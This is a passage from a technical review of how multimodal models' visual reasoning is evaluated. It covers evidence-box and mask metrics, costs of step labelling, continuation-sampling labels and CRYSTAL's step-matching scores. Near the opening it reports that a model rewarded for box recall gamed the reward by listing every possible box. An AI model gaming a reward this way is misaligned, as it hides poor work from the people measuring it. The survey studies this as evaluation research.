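Only recall shows that the model has half of what it needs. But recall alone is easy to game. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model rewarded in training for covering every required box tended to list every possible box. The paper therefore adds a precision term, which takes each box the model draws, finds its best overlap with a required box, and averages the results. A model that draws two perfect boxes and eight useless ones then gets 1.0 for recall and 0.2 for precision, or 0.6 on average.

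Covering every required region is much harder than finding one. In Sci-MMR, a task involves nine figure panels on average. Among runs in which a model cropped the figures, 62.1% hit at least one required region, but only 12.7% hit all of them. The 12.7% probably understates how often the models had all the evidence in view. A hit requires an IoU of 0.5, so a crop with more than twice the region's area fails even if it contains the whole region. The models also had the uncropped figures.

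Text can also be scored for coverage. Sci-MMR's evidence coverage is the share of reference evidence statements that a response expresses. The bar-chart model would score zero out of two.

### Right answers and right evidence on different questions

A benchmark can report high averages for answers and for evidence although few questions have both right. If a is the share of right answers and m the share of right locations, then

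max(0, a + m − 1) ≤ share with both right ≤ min(a, m).

With 60% for each, the share with both right could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Nasr Azadani and colleagues designed a metric called GROVE to deal with this. VISTAQA has 1,157 questions, and for each one a system must give an answer and a mask of the evidence. The answer score Sₐ is 1 or 0. For the mask score Sₘ, a program pairs the system's masks with the annotated ones, adds up the IoUs and divides by the number of masks on whichever side has more, so missing and superfluous masks both lower it. For 314 questions there is no valid evidence, usually because the object in the question is absent. There, Sₘ is 1 if the system marks nothing and 0 otherwise. The score for each question is

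S = √( max(Sₐ, 0.1) × max(Sₘ, 0.1) ),

and GROVE is the average of S over all questions.

A right answer with a mask score of 0.64 gets a GROVE score of √0.64 = 0.8. A right answer with a useless mask gets √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and so does a wrong answer with a perfect mask. If both are wrong, the score is 0.1. Two systems that each average 50% for answers and 50% for masks can therefore get different GROVE scores. A system scores 55% if it gets both right on the same half of the questions and both wrong on the rest, but 32% if it gets the answers right on one half and the masks right on the other.

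Something close to this happened with Gemini 3, which described the evidence in words so that SAM3 could draw the masks. It had the best answer accuracy of the 14 systems tested (62.3%) and an average mask score of 35.0%. But about 25 of those 35 points came from the questions without evidence, where it marked nothing 92% of the time and answered correctly 41% of the time. On the other 843 questions, it answered 70.3% correctly and its mask score averaged 13.8%. Its GROVE score was 39.6%, below the 45.5% of the best system, GPT-5.4 Thinking with SAM3.

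A system that gets everything wrong still scores 10% on GROVE. Most people would want to know the share of questions with both parts right, but GROVE's score doesn't measure that. When SAM3 draws the masks, a bad mask may come from an error by SAM3 rather than the system being scored.

ViEBench avoids the first drawback by reporting all four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong crop. On its reasoning questions, the open model Mini-o3 answered 58% correctly and cropped the right area for about 75%, but did both for only 47%. DeepEyes, another open model, cropped the image every time and gave a right answer after a wrong crop on 33% of the questions.

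The model Thyme has the highest figure for right answers without a right crop, 57%. It cropped the image for only 7% of the reasoning questions, so misplaced crops can explain at most 7 of the 57 points, though Li and colleagues take the figure as a sign of them. For the rest, Thyme answered from the whole image, which may have been enough. InternVL3, which had no cropping tool, answered 75% of the perception questions correctly, while the models with the tool scored between 73% and 81%.

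### How the published formats compare

The table lists the main formats and one headline result for each. All the results are for models from 2025 or the first half of 2026. Wang and colleagues published the TreeBench benchmark along with their training method.

| Benchmark | Questions | Record for each question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGON | 2,445 | Boxes for all evidence needed to verify the answer | Best F1 on charts: 9.5% (Kimi K2.5) |
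| VER-Bench | 374 | Clues paired with reasoning, and boxes for the clues | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 79.0 for answers, 67.9 for clue coverage (out of 100) |
| ViEBench | 200 | Box for the evidence | Qwen3-VL-32B: right answer and right crop on 56% of reasoning questions |
| TreeBench | 405 | Box for each target object | TreeVGR-7B: 50.4% accuracy, average IoU of 44.0% |
| UltraVR | About 460 | Step questions, step answers and type labels | Average accuracy 30.8% with models' own earlier steps, 80.2% with correct ones |
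| Sci-MMR | 235 | Argument graph with image regions | GPT-5.5: 67.7% accuracy, 58.5% evidence coverage |
| VISTAQA | 1,157 | Mask for each piece of evidence, or none | Best GROVE score: 45.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking with SAM3) |

DRAGON gives the model the correct answer and asks only for the evidence, so it measures whether the model can find the evidence, not whether it would have used that evidence to reach the answer. In one of its chart questions, which closely resembles the bar-chart example, the answer is 36, the difference between two data points for 1985, at 64 and 28. None of the eight models boxed both points. They boxed titles, whole trend lines or parts of the axes instead.

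DRAGON's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are probably too harsh. Annotators selected the smallest set of regions that justifies the answer, but two of the three prompts told models to include more regions when in doubt, which lowers precision. Even with the remaining prompt, though, the best score on charts was only 11.8%.

Iyengar and colleagues also tested whether annotators agree on what counts as evidence. A strict criterion required the selected regions to cover the complete chain of visual reasoning, and a looser one required only the core evidence. For the bar chart, the core evidence would be the two bars, while the complete chain would probably include the value axis too. The table shows agreement on 100 questions from each of two sources. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

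| Source | Complete chain | Core evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 87% (kappa 0.66) | 83% (kappa 0.59) |
| Circuits | 73% (kappa 0.46) | 85% (kappa 0.54) |

The complete chain was harder to agree on than the other criterion for circuits but not for charts, perhaps because it's less obvious where a chain of evidence ends in a circuit. A team should test both criteria on its own images before choosing one.

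VER-Bench has 977 boxes for its 614 clues but doesn't use the boxes for scoring. A language model compares all of a response's clues with all of the reference clues at once and gives an overall mark. Qiang and colleagues chose this method because the order of clues rarely matters and many matches are only partial. However, the overall mark doesn't show which clue a model got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead also calls for some caution, because the same model wrote the first draft of the annotations.

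Another VER-Bench score measures how well a model's clues support its own answer, and the models score similarly on it. Clues can support an answer even if they aren't in the image. InternVL2-8B scored 83.9 on this measure but only 16.5 on clue coverage.

TreeBench reports accuracy and overlap as separate averages, so it doesn't give the share of questions where a model got both the answer and the image region right. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 54.8%, but no overlap score, because OpenAI doesn't release o3's reasoning. ViEBench's crop scores cover only open models for the same reason.

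UltraVR's jump from 30.8% to 80.2% may overstate how well models reason once they have the right facts. By the final question, a model has the correct answer to every earlier step, including steps that combine the evidence, so there may often be little left to do. The results for single steps are more convincing. With all earlier answers corrected, models were still weakest at finding and perceiving evidence, and they were highly accurate at the later kinds of step.

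Sci-MMR runs a cleaner version of this test because it gives the model only the evidence statements, and the model must work out the intermediate claims itself. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.5%, a gain of 27 points, compared with 49 points in UltraVR. On the hardest tasks, accuracy reached only 54.8%, so much of the difficulty there lies in combining the evidence.

The relation between answer accuracy and evidence coverage in Sci-MMR also changes with difficulty. GPT-5.5 answered 96.8% of the easy tasks correctly with a coverage of 66.0%, and 29.6% of the hard tasks with a coverage of 50.3%. It may have found more of the evidence on easy tasks than its coverage suggests, because coverage counts only what a response states, and a model may leave out some observations when the conclusion is easy.

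### Evidence that a box can't capture

As with the box probe, a model can find the right location and still misread what is there. In one ViEBench example, a model called Pixel Reasoner cropped the right child out of a crowded photograph but described the child as sitting when the child was standing. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models' deeper layers often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong. In Sci-MMR, models that had first answered wrongly with little of the evidence got a second attempt with a cropping tool. Even when they hit at least four required regions, only 38.7% of the answers became correct.

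Some reasoning steps rely on something being absent from the image, so they have no region to mark. VISTAQA's empty mask is a reasonable way to record this, but a system can also produce an empty mask because it failed to find anything. Across all systems, 21.8% of responses to the questions without evidence combined an empty mask with a wrong answer, and only 14.7% combined one with a right answer. The record therefore also needs a value that states what is absent, such as "no dog in the picture".

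Other evidence is spread over the whole image. UltraVR includes grids of 100 similar industrial parts in which one is defective. A box around the defective part marks the answer but leaves out the other 99, whose appearance is also evidence. Similarly, judging whether a photograph was taken at dusk may require looking at the light everywhere in it. In such cases, annotators can enter "whole image" as the link, and the check then uses only the value.

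Finally, the borders of a box are partly arbitrary. The average clue box in VER-Bench covers 0.25% of an image of about 1,500 by 2,000 pixels, the same area as a square with sides of about 87 pixels. If one annotator draws that square tightly and another leaves a margin of 10 pixels on every side, their boxes have an IoU of 0.66, even though they agree about the object. Scores can therefore depend heavily on how much overlap is required for a match. With the simplest prompt on one of DRAGON's map sets, Claude Opus 4.6 had a headline F1 of 22.9%, which rose to 35.2% when an overlap of 0.3 was enough. To choose a threshold, a team can have two people box the same sample of regions and measure how well their boxes overlap. A threshold above that level would fail models for drawing their margins differently.

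## Producing the step labels and what they cost

The most direct way to produce step labels is to have people read each solution and label every step. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *VisualPRM* to build VisualProcessBench, which contains 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps. The questions come from MMMU and four mathematics benchmarks, and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the solutions.

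### Labelling every step by hand

Thirteen people with at least a university degree did the labelling in three days, at about $37 per person per day. Their pay came to

13 × 3 × $37 = $1,443,

or about 50 cents per solution and 5 cents per step. This leaves out the researchers' own checks and the cost of running the models.

The labels were cheap mainly because the annotators' wages were low. Assuming eight-hour days, the work took 312 hours, so they earned about $4.60 an hour. At $30 an hour, the same labels would have cost 35 cents per step.

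The annotators also worked fast, averaging 42 seconds per step or 6.5 minutes per solution. The median solution has 193 words and takes about a minute to read, which leaves five or six minutes to study the image, understand a college-level or competition problem and judge about nine steps. A quarter of the solutions have more than 552 words. An annotator can easily check a chart reading such as "bar A reaches 45" in 42 seconds, but that is very little time to check a step in a geometry proof.

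Annotators saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the steps. They labelled each step positive (correct), negative (incorrect) or neutral. A neutral step contains no reasoning or adds no information, for example by announcing that the model will now go through the options. Annotators had to find every wrong step, not just the first, because newer models sometimes make a mistake and then correct it. They marked 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral.

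Knowing the correct answer doesn't help annotators much when they judge perception steps. In the bar-chart example, the answer key gives the difference as 15 but doesn't give the height of either bar. An annotator in a hurry might see that the solution ends in 15 and accept both misread heights. Showing annotators the recorded true values too would help.

Annotators could skip questions they didn't understand. This prevents some guessed labels, but it probably removes some of the hardest questions, where a model's errors may also be hardest to spot.

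To check the work, Wang and colleagues divided the data into ten batches, reviewed about 10% of each (roughly 270 steps) and sent a batch back if they found errors. If 1% of the labels in a batch are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 93%. The review is therefore likely to catch carelessly labelled batches, provided the reviewers recognise wrong labels.

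One of the published examples seems to contain a wrong label. The question asks for the largest sum of two two-digit numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is 95 (53 + 42). The model's solution includes the correct rule that the largest digits should go in the tens places. The mistake comes in the next step, which forms 54 and 32, putting 3 in a tens place instead of 4, and leads to a total of 86. The annotator marked the rule itself incorrect, perhaps because they read it in light of what followed.

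In the same example, the annotators marked 54 + 32 = 86 correct despite the earlier error, because the addition is right, but they marked the final answer incorrect. The record for the bar chart follows the same convention.

### Having people check a model's draft

A model can draft the annotations for people to correct. *BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to write reference solutions for 345 photographs that are easy to misread. In one, a dog blocks a man's face, so he seems to be wearing a dog mask.

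For each photograph, a person first recorded what it appears to show and what it really shows. GPT-4o then expanded this into a chain of five stages: initial perception, identifying what is misleading, detailed visual clues, true reality and final answer. This division of labour is sensible because GPT-4o answered only 57.1% of the benchmark's yes/no questions correctly, and the person supplies the fact it would be most likely to get wrong. However, GPT-4o may invent some of the visual clues it adds.

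Five annotators checked the chains in at least two independent rounds, which took 60 hours. That is about 10 minutes per chain and two minutes per step. Checking a further 103 edited images and their questions took about 50 hours. These figures don't include choosing the photographs. According to the *Supplementary Material for BLINK-Twice* (2025), the researchers started with about 15,000 image pairs, used GPT-4o to cut them to just over 600, and chose the final 345 by hand.

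The reviewers spent about three times as long per step as VisualProcessBench's annotators did, or one and a half times as long per round. This comparison doesn't show that drafts save time, although the tasks differ. Reference solutions warrant more care because an error in one affects every model's score.

A fluent draft can also sway the reviewer. Someone who reads "bar A reaches 45" may only check that the top of the bar is somewhere in the forties, while someone who has to work out the height without a draft will compare the top with the axis. Omissions are even easier to miss, because nothing in the draft points to a clue that it leaves out.

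Experiments on text suggest that this effect can be large. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled transcripts by topic. Their labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Suggestions made the annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model scored much higher against those labels than against labels that people produced without help.

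Some of the extra agreement may be real improvement, since a reviewer is right to accept a good suggestion. Neither experiment used images, and the effect may be smaller on perception steps because the height of a bar is less subjective than the topic of a conversation.

BLINK-Twice's results are consistent with a bias towards GPT-4o, which wrote the drafts. GPT-4o got the highest reasoning score (0.601 out of 1), ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.584), although Gemini answered 66.7% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the bias could come from there, or GPT-4o may give better explanations.

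Reviewers can write down what they see in the image before they open the draft, a precaution that adds little work. For the bar chart, they would write down two numbers. A team can also put known errors into some of the drafts and count how many its reviewers catch.

### Fully automatic evidence links

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VG-CoT*, left people out of the process altogether. Their pipeline has three stages:

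1. An object detector called YOLO draws boxes around objects, and a text reader called PaddleOCR records any words and their positions.
2. GPT-4o receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the results of the first stage. It writes step-by-step reasoning that cites the coordinates.
3. A program extracts the nouns from this reasoning. Another detector, Grounding DINO, searches the image for each noun, and the program links the resulting boxes to the steps.

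The dataset has 13,826 questions and about 56,000 boxes, or about four per question. Expanding it takes more computing and GPT-4o calls but no additional annotators.

One weakness is that GPT-4o is given the answer before it writes the reasoning, so it can work backwards. If the answer key is wrong, GPT-4o may well produce a plausible argument for the wrong answer. The boxes offer little protection against this, because Grounding DINO locates an object but doesn't check whether the step describes it correctly. For "bar A reaches 45", the detector searches for "bar" and might box the right bar or both bars, but it wouldn't check the height.

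Errors in the boxes also affect any test that uses them as the answer key. After training on this data, LLaVA-1.5-13B had a mean average precision (a standard score for object detection) of 48.7% for locating evidence, and only 32.4% on questions about text in photographs. Lim and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difficulty of locating small, dense regions. But the answer key was the pipeline's own boxes, so some of the model's apparent errors may actually be detector errors.

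The data seems useful for training. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 48.7% to 62.5% accuracy on the dataset's test questions, though some of that gain may come from practice with the same kinds of question. Wrong links are a bigger problem in a benchmark, where each one risks penalising a model for a correct step, than in training, which can tolerate a fair number as long as most are right.

### Labels from sampled continuations

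It is possible to label steps without anyone, human or model, judging them. Wang and colleagues did this for VisualPRM400K, which they built to train a process reward model, a model that gives each step of a solution a score. Models from the InternVL2.5 series wrote four solutions per question. The researchers divided each solution into at most 12 steps, cut it off after each step in turn and had a model complete it 16 times. The score of step i is

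mᵢ = (continuations that reach the right answer) / 16,

and the step counts as correct if mᵢ is above 0. This needs only an answer key, and it produced labels for about 2 million steps in 400,000 solutions.

The reasoning behind the method is that a mistake should make the right answer harder to reach. However, one success in 16 is a very low bar. Suppose that a false step derails the solution so badly that each continuation can only guess among four options. The chance that at least one guess is right is

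1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99,

so the false step gets the label "correct" 99% of the time. With eight continuations, the figure would be 90%. More sampling normally makes an estimate better, but under this rule it makes the label more lenient. Open-ended questions are less exposed. If each continuation has a 1% chance of stumbling on the answer, a false step passes about 15% of the time.

A higher threshold has the opposite problem: it can reject true steps. If a step needs at least 11 successes out of 16, guesses among four options will almost never meet the threshold. But on a hard question, where the model reaches the right answer only half the time even from a true step, about 90% of true steps will fail as well.

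Wang and colleagues also trained process reward models with thresholds of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. These scored 60.2 to 61.0 out of 100 on VisualProcessBench, slightly below the 62.0 of the model trained with a threshold of 0. This is a reason to use the lenient rule for training, but it doesn't make the individual labels accurate.

*VRPRM* (2025) uses two thresholds, 0.125 and 0.75, to filter out ambiguous scores. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 0.25 on average, which lies between the thresholds. The paper acknowledges that nobody has verified the final labels by hand.

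No threshold would catch the errors in the bar-chart example. Once the model has written 45 for bar A and 30 for bar B, almost every continuation will subtract and get 15, so the second misreading scores close to 16 out of 16. Continuation sampling relies on final answers, so like answer-only scoring, it can miss errors that still lead to the correct answer.

A step can also score low when nothing is wrong with it. In one example from VisualPRM400K, the task is to find the date in a letter. The solution begins with a plan to look for the date, which a human annotator would probably mark neutral. Only one of the 16 continuations from that step succeeded, and if none had, the step would have been labeled an error. A later step gives the date as 11/20 and scores 9 out of 16. The final answer, also 11/20, scores 0, perhaps because the answer key has the date in another form.

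### How continuation labels compare with other labels

Text-only reasoning research has run into the same problems. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the score estimates whether the model completing the solution can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. A weak model can fail even from a correct step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) point out that a model that repairs its mistakes makes false steps look correct. This matters more as models get better at correcting themselves.

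In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from different sources and measured how well each model found the first error in a written mathematics solution. The model trained on continuation labels had an average F1 of 40.1, compared with 46.5 for one trained on labels from a judge (a model prompted to label the steps) for the same 860,000 solutions. A model trained on human labels scored highest, at 56.5, with less than a third as much data (about 264,000 solutions). Those were different solutions, though, so this comparison isolates the effect of the label source less well.

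In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) labelled the same image-reasoning steps twice, once with 16 continuations and once with a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini. For incorrect samples, the two methods agreed only about 20% of the time. That alone doesn't show which method was wrong, but the judge's labels produced better process reward models. The judge classified 86% of the errors it found as perception errors. That share could differ for other kinds of image, because most of the data consists of abstract shape puzzles.

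Continuation sampling marked about 10% of the steps in VisualPRM400K incorrect, while people marked 28.5% of those in VisualProcessBench incorrect. A lenient rule would produce a gap in this direction, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the datasets differ. VisualPRM400K includes everyday photographs, charts and documents, whereas VisualProcessBench has only college-level and mathematics questions, and different models generated the solutions. VisualPRM400K also has fewer and presumably broader steps (5.6 per solution against 9.4) and no neutral label. Excluding neutral steps from VisualProcessBench would raise its incorrect share to 31.7%.

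The automatic figure also varies between versions of the dataset. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* that only 3.57% of the 3.17 million steps in a later version count as incorrect under the same rule. They also found signs that steps with only a few successes are often mislabelled. They trained one model on the quarter of the solutions with the lowest average scores, and another on a quarter chosen to include solutions with both correct and incorrect steps. The second set had a similar share of incorrect steps (11.0%, compared with 12.6% in the first) but higher average scores, and it gave better results.

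To find out how many errors continuation sampling misses, a team would need people to label a random sample of the same steps.

### What a step costs under each method

Generating the 32 million continuations behind VisualPRM400K also cost money. The best available figure for computing comes from *Beyond the First Error*, a paper on text-only mathematics. It reports using about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs) to label about a million steps with eight continuations each, using a small model. The table converts the reported effort into dollars, assuming $30 an hour for people and $1.50 an hour for a GPU.

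| Method | Reported effort | Time per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by hand (VisualProcessBench) | 39 person-days for 26,950 steps | 42 seconds | 35 cents |
| Checking drafts (BLINK-Twice) | 60 hours for 1,725 steps | 125 seconds | $1.04 |
| Eight continuations per step (text mathematics) | 23,040 GPU-hours for about 1 million steps | 83 GPU-seconds | 3.5 cents |

With 16 continuations, the cost would be about 7 cents per step, more than the 5 cents that VisualProcessBench's annotators received. Continuation sampling's advantage is scale. At the annotators' pace of about 690 steps a day, labeling 2 million steps by hand would take 2,900 person-days.

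The reference solutions for BLINK-Twice can be reused, which spreads their seemingly high cost across models. Ye and colleagues scored the reasoning of 19 models against them, bringing the cost down to between 5 and 6 cents per step for each model.

### Sending people the items on which models disagree

People's time is best spent on the steps that models are likely to mislabel. One way to find these is to have two different models label every step and see where they disagree. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method for reasoning about sound recordings, and it should carry over to images.

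Their benchmark has 3,872 solutions with 23,497 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus labelled each step independently, and the amount of disagreement determined what happened next:

- If the models agreed on every step, the solution passed. People checked a random 200 of these solutions.
- If the models disagreed slightly, two people labelled the solution independently. A third settled any disagreement, and the solution was dropped if all three gave different annotations.
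- If the models disagreed a lot, someone first checked whether the solution and its division into steps were usable. Those that were went through the same process of two or three annotators.

Members of the research team did the reviewing as part of their normal work, so there is no price to compare with the others.

The two models should come from different developers, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model labels 10% of steps wrongly. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the steps (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong), and only 1.2% of the agreed labels will be wrong. If both are wrong on 5% of the steps instead, they will agree on 90%, which leaves people less to review, but 5.6% of the agreed labels will be wrong.

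The spot check is therefore essential, because it is the only chance to catch errors that both models make. In the check of 200 solutions, two people agreed with each other on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the models' agreed labels are reliable. It would be more useful to know how often the people's labels matched the models', since two people can agree with each other and still disagree with the models. The reviewers should also work without seeing the models' labels, for the same reason that they shouldn't start from a draft.

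For images, it may be better to send people only the steps on which two models disagree, instead of whole solutions. If the models agree on 82% of steps, and agreement on one step is independent of the others, they will agree on all six steps of a typical solution only about 30% of the time. Sending whole solutions would then mean reviewing about 70% of them, although only 18% of the steps are in dispute. People reviewing single steps would still need to see the earlier steps for context.

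A cheaper option is to drop the items on which two methods disagree. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where continuation sampling and a judge placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A process reward model trained on this subset performed about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. This filtering works for training, but it would remove many of the hardest cases from a benchmark.

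A team that adopts the audio method for images would also have to change two of the method's labelling rules. The labelling models are instructed to count a false statement as an error only if a later step or the final answer relies on it. An unused misreading would therefore count as correct, which makes the labels unsuitable for measuring how often a model misreads images. The labelling models are also instructed to mark a step as incorrect if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument. Under that rule, 45 − 30 = 15 in the bar-chart example would be a third error, whereas VisualProcessBench's annotators accepted 54 + 32 = 86.

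## Scoring a trajectory against a reference solution

Once a reference solution exists, a program can compare any number of trajectories with it without anyone labeling each new response. The score depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a model's step matches a reference step. Barrios and Jin match steps by sentence similarity in CRYSTAL, a March 2026 benchmark of 6,372 questions. Of these, 47.7% are competition mathematics with figures, 31.7% are school science, and the rest are about photographs and charts.

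### Where CRYSTAL's reference steps come from

Four open models from different developers write the references. Each receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and lists the steps that justify the answer. Together they usually produce 20 to 60 steps per question, many of which repeat each other in different words.

To merge the repeats, the program uses a sentence encoder to turn each step into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. The program links any two steps with a similarity above 0.45, treats each group of linked steps as one, and keeps the most typical wording from each group. A fifth model, Molmo-72B, then checks the remaining steps for contradictions, gaps, claims that the image doesn't support and a wrong conclusion, and finally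 a person checks for the same problems.

Lists of steps that fail the checks go back to the start, which happened for fewer than 5% of the questions. The finished references average 11.6 steps, for a total of about 74,000 steps. The low rejection rate could mean that the references are good or that the checks were lenient, since a fluent draft can sway a reviewer.

### Match F1 and Ordered Match F1

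To score a response, the program compares each of its steps with every reference step. It pairs the two most similar steps first, then the most similar two among those left, and stops when no remaining pair has a similarity of at least 0.35. Each step can belong to only one pair. If the model wrote P steps, the reference has G steps and the program found M pairs, then

precision = M/P, recall = M/G, and Match F1 = 2M/(P + G).

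Suppose the reference for the bar chart has five steps:

1. The chart has one bar for A and one for B.
2. Bar A reaches 40.
3. Bar B reaches 25.
4. The question asks for the difference.
5. 40 − 25 = 15.

A model writes "Bar B reaches 25", "Bar A reaches 40" and "40 − 25 = 15". Each of these three steps matches a different step in the five-step reference solution, so precision is 3/3, recall is 3/5 and Match F1 is 6/8 = 0.75.

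Ordered Match F1 lowers the score when the matched steps come in a different order from the reference. If L is the largest number of matched steps that are in the right order relative to each other, then

Ordered Match F1 = Match F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × L/M).

The model read B before A, so L is 2 and the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Reading the bars from right to left lowers its score by a tenth, even though the order doesn't affect whether its reasoning is sound.

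### Do the models leave steps out?

Barrios and Jin tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 57.99%, but came eighth on Match F1, where GPT-5-mini came first. For 19 of the 20 models, precision was higher than recall, usually by a wide margin. Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking: the models state a few safe steps and omit the rest.

| Model | Accuracy | Steps written | Precision | Recall | Match F1 | Approximate ceiling |
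|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 5.3 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 7.4 | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 7.6 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 17.1 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.4% | 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 0.564 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7% | 3.9 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.51 |

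The last column shows how much response length limits the score. Each step can match only one other step, so a model that writes fewer steps than the reference can't score above 2P/(P + G). The column applies this limit to average lengths, which is why LLaVA can slightly exceed it. GPT-5's score of 0.612 is close to the limit for a model that averages 5.3 steps when the reference averages 11.6.

Across all 20 models, Match F1 has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of steps written (1 would mean identical rankings), but only 0.68 with accuracy. A measure of completeness should reward a model for writing more of the relevant steps, so this pattern isn't necessarily a flaw, though it is if the steps that models left out weren't needed.

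Barrios and Jin respond to the objection that their references contain too much. They argue that a model can cover most of a reference, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765, but Gemini wrote 17.1 steps per question to get there. They add that the commercial models show the same pattern although none of them helped write the references. That makes favouritism towards the reference writers less likely, but padded references would lower every model's recall. They also note that LLaVA-v1.6 and GPT-5.2 Instant write few steps but have a precision above 0.96, so the steps they do write agree with the references, though padded references would produce this pattern too.

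The low recall may have a simpler explanation in the prompts. The published prompt for the reference writers gives 15 to 20 items as typical, whereas the tested models had to give enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". Some references contain filler. The reference for a question about whether a knife is lying flat or standing up has ten steps, ending with "Select option A". In a puzzle about following a series of turns on a map, at least ten of the twelve reference steps only restate the question and the form of the answer.

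A fairer test would give the reference writers and the tested models the same instruction about length. People could also mark which reference steps a solution needs.

The results on ordering are also hard to interpret. Barrios and Jin report that no model with a Match F1 above 0.6 kept more than 60% of its matched steps in order, but their table lists six that did, including GPT-5. Comparing the scores with chance is more useful. If five steps come in random order, an average of 56% will be in the right relative order by this measure, and GPT-5, which had about five matched steps per question, scored 63.6%. With seven steps the average is 50%, and GPT-5-mini, which had about seven, scored 56.0%.

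Both models therefore did only slightly better than a random shuffle. It seems unlikely that they reason in such a jumbled order. Many perception steps have no natural order, as with the two bars, and the program may be pairing steps that don't correspond.

### When a misreading counts as a match

The model that misreads both bars writes "Bar A reaches 45", "Bar B reaches 30" and "45 − 30 = 15". Each sentence differs from a reference step only in its numbers, so the similarities are almost certainly well above 0.35. The model then gets a Match F1 of 0.75, the same as the model that read both bars correctly. Because it happened to read A first, its Ordered Match F1 is also 0.75, compared with 0.675 for the model that read the bars correctly.

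Sentence encoders are poor at numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the encoders rated the right answer as more similar to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two-digit whole numbers, the figure was 52.5%.

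CRYSTAL's encoder wasn't among the 13, and the task is harder than telling 45 from 40, because an encoder must also represent what "over" means. But even an encoder that registers a difference between 45 and 40 would solve the problem only if it scored the two sentences' similarity below 0.35.

CRYSTAL's own examples show false steps getting credit. On a chart of national savings, Gemma3-12B took the average to be 9.5% instead of 6.294%, read one year's value as 13.5% instead of 5.633%, and gave the wrong answer. Its recall was still 1.0, its precision 0.75, and its Match F1 0.857. The model wrote eight steps and the reference has six, so its precision couldn't have exceeded 6/8 even if it had read every value correctly. Barrios and Jin nevertheless say that the precision reveals the two errors.

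In a geometry problem, MiniCPM-v2.6 assumed that a triangle with two equal sides was equilateral and introduced a hexagon that isn't in the problem. All three of its steps still matched the reference, for a precision of 1.0. Its Match F1 was only 0.214 because the reference has 25 steps. Qwen3-VL-32B solved another geometry problem correctly in six steps, but its Match F1 was only 0.324 because that reference has 31.

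Barrios and Jin also compared the program's matches with a person's judgement on 100 pairs, each with one step from a model and one from a reference. They deliberately included many borderline cases. The annotator agreed with the program on 84 pairs (kappa 0.534), and all 16 disagreements were among the 53 pairs above the similarity threshold of 0.35. The program doesn't match anything below the threshold, so it couldn't have made a false match among the other 47 pairs, though the paper presents the full agreement on them as evidence that the program never matches unrelated steps.

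In nine of the 16, the program had counted a match that the annotator rejected. The published figures imply that it counted 23 matches in total, so the annotator rejected 39% of them. With so few pairs, the true share could be from about 22% to 59%, and it is probably lower in normal use, where there are fewer borderline cases. But even if only a fifth of the matches were wrong, GPT-5's precision would fall from 0.925 to 0.74.

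The ranking of models stayed the same with four encoders and five thresholds, which also reassures Barrios and Jin. But if the ranking mostly reflects how many steps each model writes, it would stay much the same with any encoder.

The references have the same weakness. If three of the four writers read bar A as 40 and the fourth reads it as 45, the clustering will probably merge the two readings. If the wrong reading survives, the later checks have to catch it.

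A team that has recorded the true values can prevent many false matches by requiring the numbers to agree within a set tolerance. To measure how common false matches are, it can change one number or colour in each of 100 correct steps and count how many still match the reference.

### Using the score as a training reward

Barrios and Jin also used Match F1 to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those with a higher reward. Their reward is

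0.65 + 0.35 × Match F1 for a right answer, and 0.105 × Match F1 for a wrong one.

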